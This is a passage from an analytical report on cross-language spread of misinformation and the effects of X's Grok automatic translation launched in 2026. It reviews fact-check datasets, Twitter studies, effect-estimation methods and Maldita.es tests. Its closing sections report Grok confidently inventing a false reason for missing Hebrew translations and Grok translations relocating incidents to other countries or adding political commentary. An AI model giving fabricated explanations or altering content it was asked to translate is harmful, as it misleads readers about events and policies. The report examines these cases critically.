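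The coders looked for wrong matches but couldn't count missed matches, which may be more common across languages. In *Claim2Vec*, for example, a general-purpose multilingual model split the moon claim into four groups, while the specialised model kept it in one. Splitting a claim makes it look like several claims that each spread less widely. Quelle and colleagues used a different general-purpose model and got similar results with three others, but all of them could share this weakness. If they do, the study understates how many claims spread from one language to another.

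### How many claims crossed

In the published version, 10.26 per cent of claims, more than 27,000, received more than one fact-check, and 32.26 per cent of these repeated claims crossed into another language. The preprint's figures were 11.7 per cent and 33.79 per cent. Later writers mostly quote the share that crossed languages, which *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) gives as around 33 per cent. This figure is easily misremembered as a third of all misinformation, but it covers only the repeated claims, about a tenth of the total.

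"A tenth" overstates the share of claims that were repeated, because it counts fact-checks rather than distinct claims. The preprint's 21,000 repeated "claims" match its 8,362 groups multiplied by the average group size of 2.52, so they are evidently fact-checks, and the distinct claims number about 8,400. The published figure of 27,000 is likewise 10.26 per cent of all fact-checks. If the groups were about the same size, it represents some 11,000 distinct claims. The share of the archive that crossed a language is then between 1.4 per cent, counting distinct claims, and 3.3 per cent, counting fact-checks.

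Quelle and colleagues also tested whether claims tend to stay within one language. They kept every link between fact-checks and reassigned the languages at random, in proportion to how common each was. If an archive had four equally common languages, chance alone would put three-quarters of linked pairs in different languages. The real groups of linked fact-checks contained multiple languages significantly less often than the shuffled groups did. This is consistent with a language barrier, but language and country are correlated. Polish fact-checkers may check the same claims because they all follow Polish politics, or because they have difficulty reading Czech. The test can't show which.

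Of the claims that crossed languages, 80.7 per cent stayed within one language family. But if the study used the top-level families in Ethnologue, the language catalogue it drew on, then English, Hindi, Spanish and Russian all belong to the same family, and the figure is weak evidence that the languages were closely related.

A claim can cross languages without crossing a border. Quelle and colleagues compared the words in multilingual groups with those in single-language groups. "Pfizer" was the most typical of multilingual groups, where it was 2.86 times as frequent as in single-language groups, but "Gandhi", "Rahul", "Delhi", "Ram" and "Priyanka" were also among the top ten. India has fact-checkers in many languages, and a rumour about the politician Rahul Gandhi can go from Hindi to Bengali without leaving the country. By contrast, "Trump" was only about half as common in multilingual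 groups as in single-language ones, and "Brazil" a quarter as common. Counting only claims that cross languages also misses those that cross borders in a single language, such as a falsehood that spreads in English from Ohio to Belfast.

How easily a claim crosses languages depends heavily on its subject. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) counted 1,070 debunks of claims that another fact-checker had already debunked. In most cases no earlier debunk existed in the same language, so the repetition was largely between languages. Every country had the same disease and vaccines, so rumours about them needed no local adaptation. By contrast, words such as "school", "city", "teacher" and "mother" appeared less than half as often in claims with several fact-checks as in claims with one. The stabbings and child-custody disputes that activists have spread abroad are closer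 to stories about a particular school or city, so general figures from the pandemic years probably overstate how easily such local incidents spread.

### How claims changed and how long they lasted

In the preprint, 56.26 per cent of linked pairs appeared within a week of each other and 68.18 per cent within three weeks. The remaining third were further apart, so a sizeable minority of claims returned after their first run. The published version adds that fact-checkers took longer to reach claims that had crossed into another language, either because the claims arrived late or because the fact-checkers were slow to pick them up.

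These intervals are too coarse to measure how long a story takes to reach another language, because they run from one article's publication to the next and a fact-checker may need days to investigate a post. The false name in the Southport case reached a large audience within hours. *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation* (Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida, 2023) measured the spread more directly by comparing the timing of retweets about the false claim that the drug ivermectin cures COVID-19. Japanese users often found and widely shared English posts before English speakers did. People looking for support for a view can find posts before they become popular, and evidently some of these users did so in a foreign language without automatic translation.

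Quelle and colleagues also found that claims changed over time. Among fact-checks in the same group that had no direct link, like the English and Turkish versions of the moon claim, average similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.73 as the time between them grew to a year. Most relevant to reframing, claims that crossed languages changed more, but this effect was tiny, though statistically significant. Each extra step in the chain between the two least similar versions of a claim lowered their similarity by 0.0625, while each extra language lowered it by 0.002, about a thirtieth as much. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of language, because a claim that enters a new language may need more steps to connect its versions, and the calculation would then attribute to those steps a change that language caused.

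The vectors are poorly suited to detecting reframing. The model's input is a sentence written by fact-checkers, who tend to tidy up the original claim. Even a faithful translation rarely scores a perfect 1 for similarity to the original, so some of the measured change comes from the model. A single different word can also alter who is blamed in a story while barely changing its vector.

People who read the texts can detect such changes, but only in much smaller samples. *Risk Communication and Infodemic Misframing in Legionella spp. Environmental Surveillance* examined 95 news items about Legionella, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, in Greek hotels. Many items repeated a figure of 50 per cent without explaining that inspectors had targeted hotels already linked to cases. In Greek, 36 of 43 items distorted the number in this or some other way, compared with 5 of 12 in German and 4 of 22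 in English. The story became more accurate abroad, the reverse of what happened with blame for the French unrest of October 2026. The foreign samples are tiny and a hotel inspection is very different from a riot, but the example suggests that distance does not always make a story less accurate.

### The people who carried material between countries

Fact-checks don't show who carries claims between languages. To study that, researchers used Twitter, which gave them fairly open access to its data before 2023. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that bilingual contacts affected what other people shared, but they averaged this effect over countries with very different shares of bilingual users. They classed users as bilingual if at least a tenth of their original posts were in each of two languages. In Norway, 46.9 per cent of users posted in Norwegian and another European language. In the United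 Kingdom, only 3.3 per cent posted in English and another one, so British readers depended on a few bilinguals at home or on foreigners who wrote in English.

Bilingual users also held somewhat more central positions in the network. Mendelsohn and colleagues measured this by betweenness centrality, the share of shortest paths between other users that run through a given person, and found that posting in two languages raised it by 13.5 per cent. When they estimated the effects separately for each country in a pair, about half were clearly positive, under 4 per cent were clearly negative, and most of the rest were inconclusive. People in Spain who posted in both Russian and Spanish were especially important for bringing in Russian material, while those who posted in Portuguese and Spanish mattered much less for Portuguese material. If bilingual users matter most where people have few other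 ways to get foreign news, automatic translation could take over the most from them there.

Mendelsohn and colleagues studied all kinds of links and hashtags, including those about television shows and job adverts. Froio and Ganesh (2018), in *The transnationalisation of far right discourse on Twitter*, studied far-right tweets, the material closest to inflammatory narratives. They collected 2,398 tweets from 2016 and 2017 by 40 accounts of far-right parties, movements and leading figures in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Users retweeted these 55,983 times, but only 1,617 of the retweets, or 2.9 per cent, crossed from one country's audience to another's. An average account received about 2,265 retweets at home and 67 abroad.

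In the same data, a third of the tweets (793) had at least one foreign retweet, so many posts crossed a border even though very little of the traffic did. Counts of claims that reached another language, like the 32 per cent from the fact-checks, also measure how many items crossed rather than how much traffic did. They rise as soon as one checker in a second language takes up a claim, however few people there had seen it.

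Froio and Ganesh then asked which tweets spread across borders. The odds were 2.6 times as high for tweets about immigration as for tweets about welfare, after controlling for how widely each tweet was shared and who posted it. The odds for economic tweets were about three times those for welfare tweets, but that estimate is uncertain and barely meets the loosest usual threshold for significance. The tweets that crossed borders mostly presented Muslims as a cultural or criminal danger, or said the economy should serve natives first. General attacks on the establishment were not noticeably more likely to spread abroad than tweets about welfare. People can follow a hostile story about Muslims without knowing local politics, whereas resentment of politicians is specific to each country.

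One of the quoted tweets shows how people used to do by hand what software now does. UKPegida, the British offshoot of a German anti-Islam movement, posted a video of a preacher in a German city square with an English caption warning that sharia law was coming. The account had chosen the clip, translated it and framed it.

Froio and Ganesh estimate that a party's tweet had a 47 per cent chance of being retweeted abroad, compared with 25 per cent for a movement's tweet. Fame mattered a lot, but it wasn't enough on its own to win a foreign audience. Giorgia Meloni, who led the Brothers of Italy party, was retweeted the most but had hardly any audience outside Italy, while the French far-right leader Marine Le Pen came second and drew the most foreign retweets. This ranking is probably out of date, given the audience Musk's posts drew during the Belfast riots.

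The 2.9 per cent is probably too low a measure of how much far-right material crossed borders, even in 2017. A retweet passes on the original post unchanged, so an Italian who copied a German video and wrote a new caption isn't counted. Froio and Ganesh could collect only the first 100 retweets of each tweet, so later retweets of the most popular ones are missing. They also left out Americans, Austrians and everyone else outside the four countries.

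### What the archives leave out

Fact-checkers select false claims that have already attracted attention. A true story with a hostile moral, such as the murder of Henry Nowak retold as an argument about migration, may never enter the archive. The best large dataset on how stories move is therefore missing many of the stories that activists can reframe most freely.

The archive also reflects where fact-checkers work. Quelle and colleagues found that 86 of the 181 organisations in the network used English, compared with 11 for Spanish and 10 for French. A claim that passes from Spanish into a language without fact-checkers appears to have stopped spreading. When a language has several fact-checkers, they check the same claims, partly because each serves its own readers. Both effects make claims look more confined to one language than they were.

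The archive records videos and images only as text. The clip of the Belfast attack would appear as whatever a fact-checker wrote about it, and a TikTok video that spread with the sound off and no caption would look the same as a text rumour. This matters because footage can cross between languages without translation, and ordinary bridge accounts handle this kind of material best.

Other studies cover more than the usual two languages, but their data come from the same years. *A multilingual analysis of pro Russian misinformation on Twitter* found false claims about the invasion of Ukraine well beyond English and Russian, and they were surprisingly popular in Japanese. Some recent publications still rely on old data. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From exported lies to verified truths*, compared 3,151 fact-checks from eight European and Latin American countries, all from 2022.

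Political scientists report that the far right has become more international since Froio and Ganesh collected their tweets. Caiani and Eren, in *The Transnationalisation of Illiberalism (and Democratic Resistance) in Europe*, say the trend is increasingly evident among both parties and movements. The Loop's *Populist publics are becoming increasingly transnational* proposes testing this online by checking whether supporters in different countries discuss the same grievances, give them similar weight and react at about the same time. Similar timing alone would be weak evidence, because news of a terrorist attack can start the same argument in Madrid and Warsaw without any posts passing between them.

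Alliance4Europe's count of Telegram channels during the Southport riots suggests far more foreign involvement than the 2.9 per cent from Twitter, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Telegram count covers the leading channels over three days of a crisis that had already drawn the world's attention, much of it in English. The Twitter figure is based on retweets of 40 accounts over many months in four languages.

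Researchers could update the baseline by running the same model, with the same threshold, on fact-checks from 2024 to 2026. If the share of repeated claims that cross languages rose, translation would be only one possible cause. Meta, which pays many fact-checkers, ended its programme in the United States in 2025, and fewer English fact-checks would change the share even if claims spread exactly as before. Comparing only organisations that were active throughout would remove part of that problem, but it would still miss posts that people read only in automatic translation.

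## Automatic translation on X since spring 2026

X introduced automatic in-feed translation in stages, and observers give start dates ranging from late March to early May 2026. The disagreement matters because measuring the feature's effect requires knowing when it began and for which readers.

### When the feature arrived

Some months after Grok began to replace Google Translate in June 2025, Ray Hotate, an engineer at xAI, announced that all US users had automatic Grok translation into English from languages around the world. Social Media Today described this mainly as a better engine behind the "Translate post" option, but added that Grok's translation was on by default once a user had set a preferred language. Some Americans may therefore have seen foreign posts automatically translated into English well before spring 2026.

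In late March 2026 X switched on automatic translation between Japanese and English, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Welcomes Growing Exchanges with Japan via X*. X also began to recommend the translated posts. On 29 March, according to Mendès France, Musk wrote that Grok's automatic translation and recommendation of posts in other languages was starting to work. Cubbins of PiunikaWeb wrote that this early version reached only the United States. But both Jiji Press and Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* describe Japanese users seeing foreign posts in Japanese at the same time. X probably started with one language pair and switched on translation for readers of both languages.

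On 7 April Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced the worldwide release. Cubbins reported that it would arrive gradually over the following days. But 黄瓜汽水 (2026), in *推特是全世界人民的弱智吧*, an essay for the Chinese site Huxiu, recalls that many people found their home page entirely in their own language overnight in late April or early May. The slow release could explain the gap, and so could X later recommending more foreign posts, since readers who see few of them will hardly notice the translation.

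PiunikaWeb (2026) found on 8 April that readers could turn off automatic translation only one language at a time, using a gear icon beside any post translated from that language. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* proposes making translation opt-in. Readers would set rules such as "never translate English or Japanese" and see the original beside the translation, with a badge for the model's confidence and corrections from other users.

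X's pay rules also affect who gains from translation. X shares revenue with popular accounts according to how many people see their posts. In March 2026 Bier announced that views from an account's home region would count for more, partly because users in many countries were posting about American politics for the money. Social Media Today reported that Musk cancelled the change before it took effect, after criticism from prominent accounts. Weeks later, translation gave those accounts a larger foreign audience to earn from.

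X can also decline to translate posts. *How X got into a muddle over ‘inflammatory’ posts in Hebrew* (al-bab, 2025) reports that in November 2025, readers who clicked "translate" on Hebrew posts got a translation of some and, for others, a message that X did not support Hebrew. Grok told users that X had chosen not to translate Hebrew posts that AI had classed as inflammatory. X made no official comment, and a chatbot is not a reliable source on its owner's policy. If Grok was right, X was able to withhold translations of inflammatory posts some months before it began to recommend translated posts.

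Meta has since begun testing its own version of the feature on Threads, its rival to X. Hutchinson (2026), in *Threads tests automatic post translations*, reported on 6 December that the test would show users in the United States Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts in English.

### Russian disinformation in ten countries

The ATAFIMI project tracked Russian information manipulation in Spain, Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela from 1 April to 30 June 2026. *Grok’s automatic translation in X expands the reach of disinformation*, by the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake, presents the results. The text says the feature "appears to have contributed" to carrying stories into regions where monitors had not seen them before, which is a more cautious claim than the title makes.

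Three observations support the claim. First, a false story spread about Péter Magyar, who defeated Viktor Orbán in Hungary's parliamentary election in April. It claimed that his former wife had written a book accusing him of abusing children and animals. She said no such book existed. A Russian-language post with the story reached a million views, "partly boosted" by X's translation. Second, more than 175 posts on X, in various languages, carried a doctored video of a speech by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. One of them, in Russian, drew over 20,000 likes and comments from people who wrote in other languages. Third, monitors in Argentina saw more posts claiming that Ukraine attacks civilians, a story they already knew from Europe, and suggested that translation may have helped spread them.

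StopFake's only direct evidence is comments in other languages. They show that the post reached people who don't normally write in Russian, but not that those people needed Grok to read it, because many people in Ukraine, Georgia and Lithuania understand Russian and write in their own language. Comments in Spanish or Japanese would be much better evidence, but StopFake doesn't break the comments down by language.

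The dates also conflict, because StopFake says the feature started in late April, more than two weeks after the worldwide release. Hungary voted on 12 April, and the story about the book was part of a campaign by Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, to discredit Magyar while he was still a candidate. If the Russian post went up during the campaign and StopFake's date is right, most of the post's views probably came before translation was available. If the worldwide date is right, translation had only five days to influence what people read before the vote. "Partly" could also mean almost any share of the million views, from a few per cent to most of them.

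The monitoring started six days before the worldwide release, so there is no earlier quarter without the feature to compare with, in which the same people used the same methods in the same countries. A story that appears in a region "for the first time" may have been there earlier, when nobody was looking for it. For Argentina, there is a simpler explanation. Half of the ten countries speak Spanish, so readers in Buenos Aires could follow a Spanish post from Madrid without translation.

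Much of what the monitors found did not depend on X. A fake video in which the Swedish king refused to shake Zelensky's hand reached 1.1 million views as a YouTube Short. A TikTok post with 17,700 likes paired a real 2024 speech by Magyar with a false translation that turned his criticism of Orbán into an attack on Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The mistranslation was deliberate, and an accurate automatic translation would have exposed it.

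In Venezuela, by contrast, Cazadores de Fake News, a local organisation that works with the project, reported that the state teams that used to turn geopolitical propaganda into viral campaigns remained dismantled, and that Russian stories had shrunk to plain press releases. The doctored Zelensky video still reached the country. The worldwide release of automatic translation covered Venezuela too, but translation evidently didn't replace the people who had adapted and promoted the material.

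### French influencers and their foreign audiences

In France, the people who spread the stories have credited translation. Mendès France describes the case of Brivael Le Pogam, who runs the AI start-up Argil, posts about politics and is close to the far-right party Reconquête. In spring 2026 Le Pogam posted in French, and Musk, who could read the posts in translation, began to reply. On 15 July Le Pogam commented in French on a post of Musk's about Marine Le Pen, and Musk answered the next day with "Oui". On 9 October Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who posts only in Spanish, reposted a long text in French by Le Pogam about ending public broadcasting. By late October Le Pogam had started to write in English because, according to Mendès France, he had found his foreign readers through translation and no longer needed it.

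In another exchange, on 1 August, Alice Cordier, who leads the French far-right women's group Némésis, complained in French that X had suspended several Catholic accounts. Musk replied "Checking", and all of the accounts were back within the hour. Cordier thanked Le Pogam first and then Musk.

Le Monde reported that Cordier, Le Pogam and the influencer Thaïs d'Escufon had used images of the 17 October violence in France to address foreigners, above all supporters of Donald Trump. Le Pogam told the newspaper that such stories owed much of their success to translation and that he had gained 40,000 followers in two weeks.

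The only number given is the 40,000 new followers, and it is weak evidence about the effect of translation. Le Pogam supplied it himself, and he sells AI tools, so he has reason to praise what AI can do. During those two weeks, riots dominated the news, and a head of state and the owner of X probably reposted the account. Either the riots or the reposts could bring a French account tens of thousands of new followers. Judging his claim requires knowing how many of the 40,000 read X in a language other than French and how fast the account was growing before.

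How Musk found Le Pogam is better evidence than the follower count. According to Mendès France, Musk doesn't read French, and without translation a bilingual admirer would have had to show him the account. That could have happened. Mendès France notes that such contacts existed before, and that Némésis activists appeared on stage at a Tommy Robinson rally in London in May. He argues that translation made these contacts permanent, so that any account can draw on the others' audiences at any time.

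If this is how the feature works, most of its effect may come from a few very prominent readers. Translation might change nothing for nearly all French accounts but bring a few to the attention of someone with a vast following. An average over thousands of accounts would then show a small effect and hide the larger effect on those few.

### The argument in Japan

Japanese users got the feature first and have debated it most fully. Early exchanges were friendly. On 26 March an artist posted a drawing of American servicemen marvelling at the bacon in a grill restaurant in Sasebo. The post got about 24 million views, and former servicemen replied with their own memories. An American's post about southern barbecue went viral in Japan. Sarah Rogers, a US under secretary of state, told reporters it was no coincidence that friendly exchanges had surged between Japan and the United States, given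 their good relations.

The friendly start may not be typical, because X's first language pair joined two allied countries whose citizens mostly like each other. The first week of automatic translation between Armenian and Azerbaijani, for example, could be very different.

The sociologist Masahiko Shoji offered the artist's post as an example of what language barriers had prevented. He also expected Japanese technical research to reach foreign readers much sooner. The national newspaper Asahi Shimbun saw both risk and hope, and wrote that some people were revising their views after exchanging messages with people from countries they had thought they disliked, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Rebuilding the Tower of Babel", "The Largest Cultural Exchange Ever"*. 黄瓜汽水 gives similar examples from other languages. In one, Korean and Japanese speakers were surprised to learn from a post in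 Spanish that people outside Asia can also lose a job over a tattoo.

Others saw hostility spread just as easily. Al Bawaba reported in *X accused of ruining Japan's reputation by former TV presenter* (2026) that Kanon Aoki, a former television presenter, complained in April that posts by a tiny minority were giving foreigners a bad impression of the Japanese. According to Unseen Japan, the Japanese-Brazilian novelist Yuu Kamiya objected that the software shows readers things the author never wrote.

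An example with invented numbers illustrates Aoki's complaint. Suppose 1 per cent of Japanese posts insult foreigners, and X shows Americans 1 per cent of ordinary Japanese posts but 5 per cent of insulting ones, because those draw more replies. Out of every 10,000 Japanese posts, Americans would see 99 ordinary posts and 5 insulting ones. Insults would then make up nearly 5 per cent of what Americans read from Japan, even though Japanese people write no more of them than before. Accurate translation would not correct this distortion, because it comes from which posts X recommends.

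People who already want to make a case against a country can also use posts by a minority of its users. In July, People's Daily Online's *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (2026) presented translated posts as evidence that Japan denies its atrocities in the Second World War. People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and Chinese state media had made this accusation for decades using their own translators. Foreign readers can now come across such posts themselves, which is more persuasive than reading a party newspaper's selection. Other stories were about China. 黄瓜汽水 describes Indian users who invented a Chinese caste system and illustrated it with pictures and videos taken from elsewhere. Chinese readers saw the posts in Chinese and ridiculed them.

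None of the participants in the debate counted anything. Each side chose memorable posts, and people are most likely to remember posts that went viral. These examples show that translated feeds carried both friendly and hostile material, but not which gained more.

### How to estimate an effect

Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu studied eBay by comparing the change where a new tool applied with the change where it didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers could use the same method on X's staged release. In the first days of April, Japanese posts were already reaching English-language readers in translation, while most other languages were supposedly not due to be included until the worldwide release. Suppose a researcher knew what share of each post's views came from people who use X in English. The following numbers are invented.

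| Invented figures | Mid-March | First week of April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese posts: share of views from English-language readers | 2% | 9% | +7 points |
| Polish posts: share of views from English-language readers | 3% | 4% | +1 point |
| Difference between the two changes | | | +6 points |

The Polish posts show how much foreign readership would have grown anyway, perhaps because of some event that interested everybody. The estimated effect of the feature is what remains after subtracting that growth:

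effect = (9 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 6 points.

The method assumes that, without the feature, the shares in the two languages would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the feature, but a researcher can check whether the two shares moved together in the months before it was introduced. If the Japanese share was already climbing by a point a week in February and the Polish one was flat, the estimate of six points is too high.

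News events can easily break the assumption. If the researcher had used Hungarian posts for the comparison instead, Hungary's election campaign would have drawn foreign readers in the same week. If that had raised the Hungarian share from 2 to 7 per cent, the estimate would have fallen to (9 − 2) − (7 − 2) = 2 points, although the feature's true effect would have been the same. The researcher can compare with many languages, so that no single country's news dominates, or follow the same authors on a platform that didn't translate automatically, such as Bluesky. If a Japanese author's foreign audience grew there too, the news was probably responsible.

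Automatic translation may also have affected the comparison languages. Space in a feed is limited, so showing more Japanese posts leaves less room for Polish ones. If the Polish share would have risen to 5 per cent but lost a point to Japanese posts, the true effect is 5 points and the table overstates it. The problem is worse after the worldwide release, which left no untreated languages for comparison.

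The gradual release would bias the result the other way. If only 40 per cent of English-language readers had the feature in that week, a six-point rise across all of them implies a rise of about 6 / 0.4 = 15 points among those who had it, assuming the other readers didn't change. Americans may also have had some translation since 2025, in which case the estimate would measure the step from partial to full translation.

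A few very popular posts can also distort the average. Suppose a thousand Japanese posts draw an average of 5,000 foreign views each, and one more draws 20 million, as the drawing from Sasebo may well have done. The average rises to about 25,000, and a researcher would report a fivefold increase caused by a single post. Statisticians usually deal with this by comparing medians or logarithms, which reduce the weight of extreme cases. But Le Pogam's rise was also an extreme case, so these methods would play down the most plausible way in which translation helps a political movement. It would be better to report both the views of a typical post and the share of all foreign views that goes to the top few.

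The hardest problem is that X started translating posts at the same time as it started recommending them to people who did not follow their authors. The six points combine both effects, so it is unclear from them whether a setting that simply translated every post would have done the same. Readers who already followed Japanese accounts before March offer a partial solution. They see posts from those accounts without any new recommendation, so if they replied to them more often after March, translation is the likelier reason. But Americans who follow Japanese accounts are unusually interested in Japan, and some read Japanese, so the result wouldn't hold for everyone.

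Even with a reliable estimate of foreign views, a researcher has to compare kinds of post as well as languages to show whether the feature favours inflammatory narratives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that foreign views of ordinary Japanese posts rise from 100,000 to 400,000 and those of hostile posts from 10,000 to 60,000. Both groups gained from the feature, but views of hostile posts grew sixfold and views of ordinary posts fourfold, so the feature would have favoured hostile posts. If both had grown fourfold, it would have favoured neither, but foreign views of hostile posts would still have quadrupled.

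X could answer most of these questions in a week by switching translation off for a random sample of users and comparing them with the rest. Outsiders can see how many views a post has, but not its viewers' languages. They can count replies by language, as ATAFIMI's monitors did informally, but people who reply are a small, argumentative minority of readers.

### A proposal, and a lesson from Xiaohongshu

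As of early December 2026, no study appears to have estimated the effect of X's switch to automatic translation. *Does Automatic Translation Reshape Political Attitudes?*, a draft that circulated in April, sets out a plan to test whether translation exposes readers outside the English-speaking world to more American conservative content, and whether that content changes their view of Trump. The author expects translation to increase this exposure because earlier research suggests that X's recommendations favour the right. One experiment, summarised by Nature Asia, found that X's algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts.

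The first part of the plan is an audit with dummy accounts in Korean, Japanese, Portuguese, Arabic and German. Each would follow three to five non-political accounts, and researchers would record whatever X recommended to it for four weeks before and four weeks after the worldwide release. They would then compare the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning posts among the translated political posts with the ratio in English-language political content generally. A dummy account has no friends or history, so differences between what X shows it in March and in May can't come from its own behaviour, as they could with a real user.

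The timing is a serious obstacle, however. The draft mentions the announcement of 7 April, so it was written too late for accounts to be set up four weeks earlier. If some countries got the feature only in late April, as StopFake and 黄瓜汽水 suggest, there may have been time for a short baseline there. Otherwise the audit can show only what translated feeds contain, not what translation changed. The comparison with English poses a subtler difficulty, because a finding that translated posts lean right would not show that translation caused the lean if X's English feeds lean the same way.

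In the second part, 800 to 1,000 Korean adults would look at an imitation X feed of eight posts. Half would find four translated pro-Trump posts in it, and the other half neutral international news. Half of each group would see a prominent label saying that the posts were translated, and the rest a faint one like X's own. The participants would rate Trump out of 100 before and after. Because they would be assigned to the feeds at random, any difference between the groups could be attributed to the posts. If the prominent label weakens the effect, then X's faint label leaves translated posts with more influence than they would have under a clearer one, which X could easily adopt.

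The only large study of how people received built-in translation by language models, by He, covers opinions of the tool on Xiaohongshu. After cleaning, the dataset held 6,723 comments on 11 official posts. Two language models classified each comment, and the analysis kept only the 4,519 on which they agreed. A person checked 452 of these and mostly agreed with the models (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The discarded third probably contains a higher proportion of ironic and mixed comments, which is another reason to treat the 78 per cent favourable figure with caution.

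Opinions varied with what was being translated. Of the comments about translated posts and comments, 80.5 per cent were favourable and 15.4 per cent unfavourable. For direct messages the figures were 58.3 and 38.2 per cent, though based on only 144 comments. People may be more tolerant of small translation errors in strangers' posts, which make up most of what X's feature translates, than in messages addressed to them.

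The Xiaohongshu case also shows why comparing activity before and after translation is introduced can mislead. The company launched translation in response to the Americans who had just arrived from TikTok. Conversations between Chinese and Americans therefore increased enormously between December and February, mostly because of the newcomers themselves, though translation may have kept them talking. Similarly, if X started with Japanese because English speakers were already showing more interest in Japanese posts, some of the growth after March would have come anyway.

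### The eBay estimate

The closest reliable estimate of how machine translation affects traffic between languages still comes from eBay. American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 10.9 per cent after eBay replaced Bing's translation of search terms and listing titles with its own in 2014. An earlier version of the paper by Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu estimated the rise at 17.5 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

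The effect was larger for cheap goods, goods that differ from one seller to another, listings with long titles and inexperienced buyers. This fits the idea that translation makes it easier for buyers to work out what is on offer. An experienced buyer can recognise a standard phone charger in any language, but has to read the description of a second-hand coat. If the pattern holds for posts, translation should matter most for long texts by authors the reader doesn't know, and least for posts such as a short video of a stabbing.

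The eBay study supports the expected direction of the effect on X. When text becomes easier to understand, people exchange more across languages, even when they are spending money and have reason to be careful. But the 10.9 per cent figure doesn't carry over to X. eBay replaced a mediocre translation with a better one, whereas X replaced a button that most people ignored with automatic translation for everybody, which is a much bigger change. Looking at a post is also free, so views should respond more readily than purchases. On the other hand, the eBay figure is for completed sales, and the nearest equivalent on X would be a reader repeating the story or acting on it, which is far rarer than a view.

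eBay's buyers had also come looking for something. A woman in Lima who searched for a coat would see American coats in Spanish, but only because she wanted a coat. X places a translated post in front of people who never searched for it, and the trade figures offer no guide to how many of them care.

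## Tests of what machine translation changes in a post

Machine translation can change a post in ways that reframe the incident it describes. Maldita.es tested this on X in August 2026, after French users complained about a Spanish post with two million views that showed a supposed clash with police. The original opened with a Spanish flag and the words "En España", but the French version opened with a French flag and "En France". One user objected that no French police officer dresses like the ones in the video. Maldita.es set its own account to French and saw the same version. When it switched to Italian, the post placed the clash in Italy.

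Further tests found similar errors. In two posts translated from Spanish into Italian, Italy's flag and name replaced Spain's, and one changed "a Spanish woman" to "an Italian woman". In a post with 45,000 views about a supposed fight in Alcoy, near Alicante, the translation kept the town's name but replaced the Spanish flag with a French or German one, depending on the reader's language. Several of the posts Maldita.es examined attacked immigration or repeated popular claims about gender violence.

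This kind of reframing can happen without anyone intending it. The original post described disorder in Spain, but the translation placed it in France for readers in Lyon. If the video does come from Spain, the Spanish post names the right country, and a fact-checker who reads only that post will find no error. Once a French user copies the translated caption into a new post, the mistake no longer depends on X's software.

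### Why software might move an event

Maldita.es's tests show what X displayed but not how Grok produced it, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is localisation, which Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, describes as adapting things like dates, times and numbers to the reader's country. Kaye gives the example of 123.456. Germans use a point to separate thousands, so if a translator leaves the number unchanged, German readers will take it to be a thousand times larger.

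Good translators adapt cultural references as well as numbers. In *Be My Cheese?* (2025), a study of cultural nuance in translation, one model successfully adapted "Singles Day" for Koreans as "Pepero Day", a local holiday popular with single people. For the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), a reasoning test, translators replaced places, brands and foods with Estonian equivalents in 53 items and gave the characters Estonian names throughout. Replacing a place does no harm in such a test, where it is incidental, but it would change the news in a post about a riot.

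A language model learns from existing text which words are likely to come next. French posts that start with a flag and "En" probably go on to name France more often than Spain, which would make "En France" a more likely translation. The model may also have treated the Spanish flag as a language label and swapped it for a French one, because websites and multilingual accounts often put a flag in front of a passage to show its language. That would explain the Alcoy post, where only the flag changed. Researchers could test both ideas by posting the same sentence without the flag, and then with a third country in it. If the software localises, "En Portugal" should stay unchanged in translation from Spanish into French more often than "En España".

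Names are a common weakness in machine translation. *Cultivar* (2026), a set of tests built around texts tied to particular countries, found that names of people, places and the like accounted for more than 80 per cent of the errors specific to a country and over half of all errors. These figures are shares of errors, not of sentences, and cover every kind of wrong name, so they don't show how often a model swaps one country for another.

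### Two disputed translations

Maldita.es also reported two cases in which X appeared to add or change political content. In one, a Spanish post with more than four million views read, "What is your opinion on Israel?" Several users shared screenshots and videos of an English version that described Israel as a resilient nation with a rich history and included a call for dialogue on all sides before a request for the reader's view. By 14 August, other users had added a note to the post warning about the translation. When Maldita.es tried it, X translated the question correctly.

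The evidence for this error is good, because several people recorded it independently. The retest that didn't reproduce it is only weak evidence against it, since X may have corrected the translation after the complaints. Developers train chatbots to answer questions, so a chatbot may sometimes answer a question that it should only translate.

The evidence in the Persian case is weaker. A user said that X's English translation had made his post antisemitic by turning "operatives of the evil Mohammad" into "evil Zionist and Jewish operatives", and he and others shared screenshots. A user whose post has caused offence has a reason to blame the software, and a screenshot is easy to fake, though less so when several people post the same one. Maldita.es reported the allegation but did not describe a test of its own.

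### A false reason for missing Hebrew translations

In November 2025, a rumour spread that X was refusing to translate inflammatory Hebrew posts. *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X — but it's not*, an article in the American Jewish news outlet The Forward, traces the rumour to X's failure to translate a Hebrew post advertising a pop group's single. An account called Red Pill Media shared a screenshot of an error message about Hebrew and claimed that X had dropped the language because Jews were calling for genocide on the platform. When somebody asked Grok why Hebrew was unavailable, it replied that X had disabled it because translation often amplified inflammatory material such as calls for violence. Many people took this as official confirmation.

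The Forward found that Hebrew translation still worked. The error message came from the iPhone's translation tool, not from X. The post listed only the song's composers and the members of the band, but it mixed Hebrew and Latin letters, which probably confused the software. The Forward suggests that Grok took its explanation from users who were already guessing at sinister motives under the original post. That is plausible, but confirming it would require xAI's records.

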